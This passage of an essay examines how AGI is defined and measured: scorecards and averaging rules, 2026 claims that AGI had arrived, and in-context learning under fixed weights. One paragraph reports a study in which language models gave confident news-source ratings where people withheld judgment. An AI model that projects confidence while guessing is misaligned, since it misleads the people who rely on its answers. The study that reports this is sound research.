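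Some later work cites 58% for GPT-5, a figure from an earlier version of the scores. Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 10 come from handling images and sound, 7 from reasoning and 6 from mathematics.

The scorecard specifies tasks, and graders can use whatever tests of those tasks are best at the time. Arithmetic is worth 2 points. A model with its tools switched off can earn both by scoring above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, provided that it has not memorised the answers. Deduction is also worth 2 points, and the pass mark is 86% on a logic benchmark, which is the human level. The induction test used two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. A model earned nothing below the 50th percentile of human scores, 1 point from there up to the 90th, and 2 points above that. Picture and word versions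 were scored separately.

Another reasoning task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. A system that makes fewer than 15 errors gets 1 point, which is 1% of the total score, and GPT-5 got none. This is one of the scorecard's most direct tests of learning from feedback. Somebody who shares Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency at gaining new skills would presumably give it far more weight.

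Memory storage covers how well a system retains information. It includes linking pieces of information (4 points), remembering the gist of stories and events (3) and exact recall (3). One task is to apply a user's rules, preferences or corrections consistently without a reminder, as the bookkeeper wanted the assistant to do on Friday. One sample prompt is a request for a balance sheet in a format that the user discussed with the system earlier that week.

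Both models scored zero on all three parts. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a commentary co-written by one of the scorecard's authors, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attributed this to the models' frozen weights. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps but thought that storage would need a breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and document search as workarounds that disguise missing memory. That view is disputable, and a grader who rejected it and let a product use its saved notes might well award some of the 10 points.

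These results are from 2025. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is not a score for GPT-6 Astra or any other recent model.

### How much one zero should cost

Suppose a later model scored 100% on nine abilities and 0% on memory storage. Its average would be 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and warn that a system with this score would be "functionally impaired" by amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. An average doesn't reflect that limit, because a zero on one of ten abilities lowers it by only ten points, however much the missing ability impairs the whole system.

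If the weakest ability sets the score, the same model gets 0%. It also gets 0% by the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, because a single score of zero makes the product zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored GPT-4 and GPT-5 with a formula that covers all of these rules:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

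Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As p approaches −∞, only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1 and calls the result the area under the curve.

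The GPT columns in the table below use the version of the data in which GPT-5 averages 58%. The other two columns show the results of the same formula for the model with no storage and for one that scores 90 on everything.

| Rule | Nine perfect, storage at zero | All ten at 90 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 90% | 90% | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 81% | 90% | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0%, or 25% by Fourati's method | 90% | 0% | 16% |
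| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's area under the curve | About 38% | 90% | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's true geometric mean would be zero, because its scores include a zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces each zero with one millionth of a full score to keep the formula from breaking down. The tenth root of a millionth is about a quarter, so nine perfect scores and a zero give 25%. GPT-5's 16% depends more on the size of this replacement value than on what GPT-5 can do, since using a millionth of a millionth would have lowered it to about 4%.

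Even with a true zero, the geometric mean is very sensitive at the bottom of the scale. If the model with nine perfect scores earned 1% on storage, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 63%, and at 10% on storage it would reach 79%. Its average would rise only from 90% to 91% over the same range. The geometric mean would then depend heavily on whether a grader decided that a model had remembered one thing or nothing. Fourati also simulated a model with GPT-5's other scores and 30% on storage. The average rises by 3 points, while the geometric mean, with the stand-in, rises from 16% to about 55%.

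Fourati argues that 24% is a more realistic figure for GPT-5 than 58%, partly because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of Chollet's grid puzzles. This is weak support because percentages on two different tests have no common scale. A different range of p would also have given a figure other than 24%. Fourati accepts that no single figure can capture general intelligence.

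Fourati's objection to the average is still a good one, but the strict rules have a serious problem too. A deaf person would score zero for auditory processing and therefore zero overall, which can't be right for a measure of general intelligence. Similarly, when Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each ability, GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to almost zero, because it earned full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. A test should take into account whether a system can get its work done some other way, as a deaf bookkeeper can by reading emails. It is harder to tell whether an assistant with no lasting memory can get by on notes, and we can't find out by choosing a different averaging formula.

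Every mean in the table reaches 100% only if all ten abilities do, so a model with no storage isn't AGI under any of them on the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues give. The means differ in how close they put it to 100%, which can affect the verdict if somebody accepts a lower pass mark. Khoja, for example, estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028. A model that was perfect elsewhere would need more than half of the storage points to score that high, but none to reach 90%.

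### Whether human tests are valid for machines

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Short tests can tell psychologists a lot about people because human abilities are correlated. For example, someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory in general. Legg and Hutter pointed out that such correlations aren't guaranteed in software, and Morris and colleagues wanted researchers to check that psychological tests were valid for computers before using them.

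Hendrycks and colleagues concede that tests of on-the-spot reasoning, which predict how well people do on other tests, may not do so for AI systems. They therefore treat each test as a direct measure of the skill it involves, not as a sign of overall intelligence. They also want graders to reword questions in case a developer has trained a model on the originals. They usually treat a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

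This answers part of the objection, since a model that passes a test of reversing lists of digits can do that task. But without the human correlations between skills, a pass on the sampled tasks is weaker evidence about similar untested tasks. The case for dividing the mind into these ten abilities is also weaker, because CHC theory is largely a record of which skills go together in people. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering things from the day before, which would be a startling combination in a person. The ten abilities are still a useful checklist of what people can do, but the total is harder to interpret.

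Raven's matrices show how a human test can measure the wrong thing in a model. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text instead of images, and that models did much worse on an ARC puzzle when it was enlarged without changing its logic. The models probably failed more because of perception than reasoning, so a scorecard that tests both can count the same weakness twice. Scoring the image and text versions separately at least makes the double counting visible. GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 for speed for a similar reason. It reads, writes and calculates much faster than people do, but it was slow at tasks involving images, sound or a mouse, and beating humans by a wide margin earns no extra points.

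The equal weights have a similar difficulty, because the score depends on where one ability ends and another begins. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 10% for each ability because they want to reward breadth and don't know which abilities matter most in AI systems. If memory storage and retrieval counted as a single ability, each of the nine remaining abilities would be worth 11.1%. Without any improvement in either model, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 61%, and the score of the otherwise perfect model with no storage would rise from 90% to 94%.

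"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. It recommends publishing a system's scores on all ten abilities alongside the total. It also expects different people to grade the same system differently, so a gap of a few points between two models probably doesn't mean much.

### A profile instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal from a Google DeepMind group that includes Morris and Legg, lists ten faculties of its own and has no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

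Their list separates learning, which means acquiring something new, from memory, which means keeping it. This distinction is useful for judging fixed-weight systems, because in-context learning could earn a high score for learning without improving memory. An assistant might take in a new tax rate during one session, for example, and lose it by the next.

To build a profile, evaluators would give a system a broad set of private tasks that an independent party has checked. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who represent the population and have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would then calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms. Because the people and the system would take the same test, evaluators would not have to borrow pass marks from separate benchmarks. Levels of AGI uses a different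 comparison group, made up only of people with the relevant skill. On a tax problem, for example, an assistant might do better than most adults but worse than most accountants.

Burnell and colleagues say a system above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. This requirement is stricter than it sounds, because if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well under half. Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile that would count as AGI, and they call for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty.

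They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use and because the model inside may be hard to isolate. They judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, so stored notes could count. But they acknowledge that a system that looks up historical events on the internet is showing that it can search, not that it remembers. They partly address this by giving the human participants the same tools. They add that many current systems learn only during training or within their context, and that a truly adaptable system should be able to retain new knowledge and skills. A system with fixed weights could therefore meet their standard for memory, but not if it forgot everything between sessions.

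The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and no real model has one yet. Good tests already exist for some faculties, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In March, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, to help fill these gaps. Until better tests exist, learning will be one of the hardest abilities to score, and it is also the one most in dispute for fixed-weight systems.

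## Who said AGI had arrived before September 2026, and on what grounds?

Other people had been announcing AGI for more than three years by the time Greg Brockman spoke about Astra in September 2026. They meant different models and gave different reasons. Some thought a language model qualified because it could take on almost any subject. Others compared models with individual people, or were impressed after giving them a lot of work.

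### Generality at any level

In March 2023 a team at Microsoft argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI that year, and Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that many critics accused the team of hyping GPT-4 for commercial purposes. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "still flawed, still limited".

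Later that year Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, dropped the word "incomplete" in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They predicted that people would come to see the leading models of 2023 as the first true AGI, as they now see the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Today's computers are far faster and more reliable than the ENIAC, but its users could already program it with sequences, loops and conditions, which its predecessors couldn't handle. The ENIAC was general because people could give it new programs. It didn't have to write them itself, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether a model learns.

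Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied that breathless predictions about AGI were not new and were still wrong. He also recalled that Altman had said, perhaps as a joke, that "AGI has been achieved internally", and had withdrawn the remark within hours.

The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) revived the argument from generality in January 2026 in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*. He wrote that at least one company's model had reached AGI, though nobody would ever know which was first. His core argument, which Willison (2026) quotes, is that developers trained every earlier landmark system, from the Perceptron to AlphaFold, for one purpose, while language models turned out to be useful for many more.

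That contrast is real, but it doesn't specify how well a system must perform. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, observes that the original ChatGPT of 2022 was already "general", unlike earlier AI, although it was below human level in most respects. If generality is enough, AGI arrived then. On Google DeepMind's scale of levels, ChatGPT was only an Emerging AGI.

### The comparison with individual people

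*Nature* published a much more careful case in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the leading language models of the time had it. The four of them work in philosophy, linguistics, and computer and data science. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They explained this as having sufficient breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and sufficient depth, meaning strong performance within those areas.

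They argue largely by rejecting requirements for general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, lists four that they reject: perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design, and abilities beyond those of people. No individual knows everything or can do every job, yet we still consider individuals generally intelligent. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

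They set no pass mark. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site that quotes the essay at length, has them saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They rely on clear cases instead. A person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, however fast it is at sums, and the question is which of the two a language model resembles. To answer it they describe a cascade of evidence with three levels:

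- The Turing-test level asks for basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges in such a test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual human.
- The expert level asks for gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
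- The superhuman level asks for revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues hold that current models reach the first two levels. They don't require the last level, because hardly any human reaches it. They also argue that we should judge whether machines understand something the same way we judge other people, by what they say and do and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads.

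The essay answers several objections on this basis. It responds to the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories and cognitive biases. It argues that intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Another objection is that models do nothing until somebody asks. The essay compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which also spoke only when asked, and argues that a source of accurate answers would count as intelligent even if it never set itself a goal.

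One objection is that children pick up a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Anyone who shares Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning will reject this argument. Elisa Freschi, a commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the gap between how much data children and models need is so large that they must be learning in different ways.

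The chess comparison is also limited when applied to fixed weights. It concerns how long it took to acquire a skill, and doesn't cover a player who can never learn another one. Both masters can still study a new opening next week and play it next month. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues also object to people who demand "instant learning" from AI, since nobody asks that of a human. That is fair, but people ordinarily expect a bookkeeper to remember on Friday what a client said on Monday.

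Another commenter, David Duffy, offered a better defence. He likened a model that cannot recall earlier conversations to a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and did not think such memory loss stops someone from being generally intelligent. His comparison fits the essay's argument from clear cases better than its opening definition, which requires the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people do. A patient who forgets each conversation cannot do many ordinary jobs. So whether a model without lasting memory counts as AGI can depend on which half of the essay one applies.

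Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, noticed the same kind of shift in Chen and colleagues' answer about bodies. They call insisting on physical abilities a human-centred bias, but their own definition is about what humans can do, so a disembodied alien might be very intelligent and still not meet it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, makes a related complaint, that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same.

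### Why the same evidence can mean less for a machine

The most persuasive part of the *Nature* essay is its argument for judging models and people fairly. A critic who says a model cannot be intelligent because it sometimes makes silly mistakes has to explain why people who make silly mistakes still count as intelligent. But a fair judge may still draw different conclusions from the same answers, depending on whether a model or a person gave them.

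The philosopher Tim Maudlin explains why with an example. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and looking harder would not be prejudice. Maudlin adds that a table of stored replies like Ned Block's could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He concludes that we should use everything we know about how an answer came about.

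The cascade has a problem even if one rejects Maudlin's view of intelligence. We can safely assume that a student who wins a gold medal in mathematics also remembers last week's lesson. GPT-5's uneven results on the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues show that we can't assume the same of models, so expert-level results support a much narrower conclusion about a model than about a person. The engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, liked the *Nature* essay and agreed that AGI had come, but called it "jagged". A jagged profile of abilities is far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others, and the cascade has no rule for handling one.

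The comparison with individuals also changes what "general" means. A typical bookkeeper cannot translate Japanese or write a contract, and she has far fewer skills than a language model. We still call her generally intelligent, in part because she could learn to do either. Chen and colleagues are right that no person can do everything, which makes the ability to learn more important as evidence that people are generally intelligent.

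### Is task performance the wrong thing to look at?

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus wrote a short response for *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues confuse doing well at tasks with being intelligent, and reach their essay's conclusion by redefining AGI.

On the first point, they argue that developers can train for a test. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman won a Turing-test competition by exploiting the judges' gullibility. More recently, medical AI models kept giving correct answers after researchers removed information that the questions depended on, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. This is a strong objection to any claim based on exam scores. It is a reason to use better tests, with unfamiliar tasks and missing information, and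 Chen and colleagues could accept all of that.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and say that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether the right process produced it. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs of people, including photographs they had never seen, yet nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly. But the way to show that pigeons don't reason abstractly is to give them different tasks and watch them fail, which is also evidence from behaviour.

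Quattrociocchi co-authored a more relevant study, in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident rating anyway. A test that counted only correct verdicts would have missed this difference, which matters in practice because an assistant that gives confident answers even when it is guessing needs somebody to check its work.

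Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite analyses from 2023 that found AI able to do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but those analyses predate the models under discussion. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from its labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on how capable the systems are.

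The charge of redefinition is partly right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and they cite Legg and Hutter's formula as a widely used statement of the idea. The formula supports their argument poorly because it scores an agent purely by results, an approach they reject when Chen and colleagues take it. Ben Goertzel's definition, which Kahn quotes from the book that helped bring the term into use, supports them better. It requires a system to learn to solve problems that it "didn't know about at their time of creation". By that standard, a list of things a model can already do is not enough, because what happens after release is central.

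Given this, they say surprisingly little about frozen weights. They list as failings that models have no persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set up, judge and correct their work, but they don't mention that the models stop learning. Persistent goals would presumably need some kind of lasting memory, but they don't draw the connection.

Both sides think commercial pressure has distorted the standard for AGI, but in opposite directions. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues think industry sets the bar too high, because companies want AI to be perfectly reliable and profitable, and nobody requires either of an intelligent person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think commercial incentives have lowered the bar by encouraging people to equate AGI with good benchmark results. Marcus has a personal stake in the argument. He founded an AI company that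 Uber bought, has written six books about AI and cognitive science, and is one of the best-known critics of claims that AGI has arrived.

### Real intelligence and imitation

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, criticizes the *Nature* essay on different grounds, which no improvement in the models would address. He argues that its definition has three faults. It is circular, because a "cognitive" task usually means one that requires intelligence. It is too broad, because it does not distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as "yellow metal" does not distinguish gold from pyrite. And it describes the effects of intelligence instead of intelligence itself. In his view, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. This capacity explains why people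 can do mathematics and science, as water's chemical composition explains why it is clear and liquid at room temperature.

The circularity is easy to repair by listing the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, and never using the word "cognitive". The complaint about imitation is harder to dismiss, because anyone who claims that AI has human-level intelligence, as Chen and colleagues did, should be ready to say what intelligence is. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise traces their claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Philosophers have argued about functionalism for decades, and a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept Chen and colleagues' conclusion.

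Feser's positive argument is less convincing. He compares computers to stage magicians, who only simulate magic, however good they get, because they use ordinary means. Computers, he says, likewise only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. But this assumes that ordinary physical means can never produce understanding, which is the point in dispute. One reader of Feser's blog asked how people come to grasp meanings, given that they too learn language from sounds, marks and other people's behaviour. The comparison also fails because a model can produce real results. A valid proof written by a model still proves the theorem, whereas a magician's assistant is not really sawn in half.

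Feser's objection doesn't apply to the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because a system that outperforms people at most paid work would satisfy it even if its intelligence were entirely imitation. His argument also doesn't depend on fixed weights. He says that further data would only make the simulation more convincing, so in his view a model that retrained itself every night would be no closer to intelligence than one that never changed.

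### Claims from people who use the systems

Others who claimed in early 2026 that AGI had arrived cared more about what they could now delegate to a machine than about the nature of intelligence. In January the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *2026: This is AGI*, an essay by two of its partners, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang. It offers what it calls a functional definition: "AGI is the ability to figure things out." The essay applies this definition to long-horizon agents, programs such as the coding tool Claude Code that work on a task for a long time without being told each step. Grady and Huang say these agents get knowledge from training, reasoning from extra computing time when the model answers, and the ability to find their way to a solution from repeated attempts.

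Their example is a company founder who needs somebody to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn and finds hundreds of people with the right job title, but the title doesn't show who is good at the job. It turns to videos of conference talks, picks out speakers whose audiences responded, and checks which of them have a real following on Twitter. Then it looks for people who have been posting less, a possible sign that they are tired of their jobs. After 31 minutes it has one candidate and a draft email.

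An agent that can do this is learning in a sense, since each failed search changes the next one, but all of that can happen inside the context window. The definition requires nothing after the task ends, so an agent that forgot the whole search by the next morning would still qualify. Grady and Huang also suggest another test, whether you can "hire" the agent. That test seems to require more, because someone who hires a recruiter expects the tenth search to benefit from the first nine.

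Grady and Huang acknowledge that agents make things up, lose context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, and they estimated that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes. They treat forgetting as a problem the harness can address by passing notes from one stage to the next and compressing a long history. They don't report whether the candidate in their example was any good or which agent found her, so the example illustrates the definition but provides little evidence that a real system meets it.

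They are equally frank about their position, writing "We are investors." The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* reports that Grady and Sonya Huang joined an "all-out charm offensive" to win a chance to invest in Etched, an AI chip start-up. A firm that invests in AI start-ups gains if founders and other investors believe that AGI has arrived, and the essay ends by urging founders to build on it.

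A month later Gordon Seidoh Worley, who has followed discussions of AGI for 25 years, made a similar claim with a different motive. Worley (2026), in *AGI is Here*, was writing about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3, both released on 5 February. He asked what he would have expected of AGI back in 2018 and came up with four criteria:

- It can think, including reasoning that is new.
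- It can plan, including plans for things that nobody has done before.
- It can achieve goals, including intermediate goals that it sets for itself.
- It is flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks that a human can do.

Worley thinks it is hard to deny that both models meet the first three. He allows some doubt about flexibility, because he can make a peanut butter sandwich and they can't. But he blames the harness for this, and expects a few weeks of work and some progress in robotics to fix it. His evidence is mostly his daily experience of writing code with the models, where he could delegate more to them than he would to a junior engineer.

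Worley calls the result "minimum viable AGI", after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He acknowledges that people often use "AGI" to mean a system with continual learning completely solved, full use of sight and sound, and a robot body, and that these models don't meet that definition. This makes his claim easier to defend than most, because frozen weights don't contradict it. But the bar is low, since a system can "attempt" most tasks without doing them well. The criteria were also reconstructed eight years later, after the models' abilities were known, so meeting them doesn't confirm a prediction.

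Some readers thought he had conceded too much and others too little. One argued that looking things up and summarising old context have limits, and that the lack of continual learning is a design problem that bigger models won't fix. That reader thought a solution might take six months or six years. Another suspected that a weak form of continual learning had already arrived, in agents that update their own notes and skills and work in groups. A third objected that AGI only means something in contrast to narrow AI, so a system that still has exceptions is just a useful narrow one.

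Worley replied that he had not been trying to make a rigorous argument. He was "freaking out" and hoped the announcement would get people to push for a pause in AI development while there was time for more safety work. He was not selling anything, but a person who wants to raise an alarm also has a reason to say AGI is here when the evidence could support a milder claim.

### Huang and Gubrud in March 2026

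The most widely reported claim of the spring came from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, on Lex Fridman's podcast in March. Fridman defined AGI, in what he called a "ridiculous definition perhaps", as a system that could do Huang's job, which meant starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. He asked whether that was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*.

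Six months later, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had defined AGI himself. The transcript shows that Huang accepted Fridman's definition and then made it easier to meet. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he pointed out. He imagined an agent that creates a simple app, which a few billion people use for 50 cents each before the business closes. Two billion customers would bring in $1 billion in revenue, but Fridman had asked for a company worth $1 billion, and few investors would pay that much for a business that was about to close.

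Huang also gave no example of an agent that had done this. He argued that it was "not out of the question", because many companies of the early internet era ran on websites no more sophisticated than what an agent can now build. He meant OpenClaw agents, which can run on models from several companies, so he did not name a particular model. If thousands of people set such agents to work and one agent succeeds, that is as much evidence of luck as of general intelligence.

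Huang then put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at "zero percent", which undercut most of his claim. Fridman's definition began with an AI able to do Huang's job, which for more than thirty years had been building Nvidia, so Huang came close to saying that AGI in that initial sense has not arrived. R&D World called Huang's working definition "modest".

Learning did not come up in the exchange, and Huang also left it out later in the interview when he described intelligence as a loop of perception, understanding, reasoning and planning. Running a company for decades requires lasting memory, but running one for a few weeks might not require much, which may partly explain the difference between the two answers. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, so Huang has a financial interest in enthusiasm about AI. Nvidia's shares nevertheless fell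 0.3% after the interview, according to Roytburg.

Mark Gubrud, who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, reportedly agreed that AGI had arrived, but the evidence for this is thin. FoxxeLabs' *NVIDIA CEO Claims AGI Achievement While New Benchmark Shows AI Still Struggles* quotes him as saying that current models are at "roughly high-human level in command of language and general knowledge" and work thousands of times faster than people. He didn't name a particular model in that remark.

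Gubrud's 2026 remark describes how much the models know and how fast they are. It doesn't address whether they can acquire knowledge or take over industrial and military work, both of which his own definition required. Inventing the phrase also doesn't make him the final authority on whether a machine fits it.

In March, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's test of unfamiliar games, while humans could solve all of it. This was some evidence that the models were bad at acquiring new skills. The gap narrowed quickly, as Astra did far better in September, apparently without any change to its weights during play.

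The table sets out how the main claims of 2026 deal with learning after release.

| Who and when | System | What counted as AGI | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital, January | Long-horizon agents such as Claude Code | Able to "figure things out" | Left to the harness, with an admission that agents lose context |
| Chen and colleagues, February | Leading language models | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | A defence of slow learning, which doesn't cover a system that stops |
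| Worley, February | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 | Thinks, plans, achieves goals and can attempt most human tasks | Openly unsolved, and not required |
| Jensen Huang, March | OpenClaw agents, no model named | Could build a company worth $1 billion, even briefly | Not discussed |
| Gubrud, March | "Current models" | High-human command of language and knowledge, at great speed | Absent from the reported remark |

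## How much can a system learn while its weights stay fixed?

Most of the people who announced AGI in early 2026 either left learning after release to the harness or didn't mention it. That may be good enough if a fixed-weight system can learn a lot from its context and notes. In experiments, a model can pick up a simple rule from two examples, and one agent that kept notes more than doubled its success rate at serving a simulated bank's customers. But agents have also done worse with notes than without them.

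### How a model can learn from two examples

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a 3 with no partner. The second number in each pair is twice the first, so the answer is 6. A program can work this out with gradient descent, which developers also use to train language models. The program adjusts a guess step by step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

Here the guess is a single weight, *w*, and the prediction for an input *x* is *w* · *x*. The error is half the average squared difference between the predictions and the correct answers:

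L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this formula, xᵢ and yᵢ are the two numbers in each example and N is the number of examples. One step of gradient descent replaces *w* with

w + (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)·xᵢ

where η (eta) is the step size. With a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.4, the calculation goes like this:

- A weight of 0 predicts 0 for both examples, which is too low by 2 and by 4.
- Multiplying each shortfall by its input gives 2 × 1 = 2 and 4 × 2 = 8, which add up to 10.
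- The step size divided by the number of examples is 0.2, so the weight rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2.
- The prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

A language model can reach the same answer without storing a new weight. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, the model uses its fixed weights to compute a query, a key and a value for each token. It multiplies the current token's query by the earlier tokens' keys to get a relevance score for each, then adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to those scores.

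Each pair is one token, with its first number as the key and its second as the value. The query is 3, so the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplied by the values, they become 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24, which add up to 30. If the layer's fixed weights also multiply the total by 0.2, the answer is 6. Both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. If the prompt contained (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, the same layer would answer 9, so it would have learned a different rule with no change to its weights.

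von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a linear attention layer can always imitate one step of gradient descent in this way. "Linear" means that the layer uses the scores as they are, whereas an ordinary attention layer first converts them into proportions that add up to 1.

One step isn't always enough. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same layer would output 12 instead of 6, because a step size of 0.4 is too large for those inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues trained layers on a stream of random problems of this type, never repeating one. They found that training sets a step size that works well on average, and that several layers in a row can do better than plain gradient descent. The training didn't specify gradient descent, but a single trained layer made almost exactly the same predictions as one gradient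 step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that a single linear layer can do no better than one such step on these problems.

### How far this carries over to large models

Large language models are much more complicated, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of how these models learn in context. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. They found that the two changed the model's predictions differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples. They pointed out that earlier experiments had trained models specifically to learn from examples, which is not how developers train language models.

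It is still unclear whether in-context learning works by gradient descent. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the idea that each layer performs one step of gradient descent a "still-debated hypothesis". *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning resembled gradient descent but also a simpler method, which gives each new item the label of the most similar examples.

In a transformer, a small neural network follows each attention layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that adding context has the same effect on the output as removing the context and making a small, simple change to that network's weights. The model's actual weights stay fixed, however, and the effect lasts only while the context is present. The result also doesn't mean that context can imitate every useful change that training could make.

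In-context learning is very efficient at first. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt improved a model as much as further training on 5,000. But adding more examples eventually stopped helping, and performance dropped sharply beyond about 900, while further training kept improving the model. The models were small by current standards, so the 900-example limit probably doesn't apply to the leading models of 2026.

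### Notes, skills and summaries

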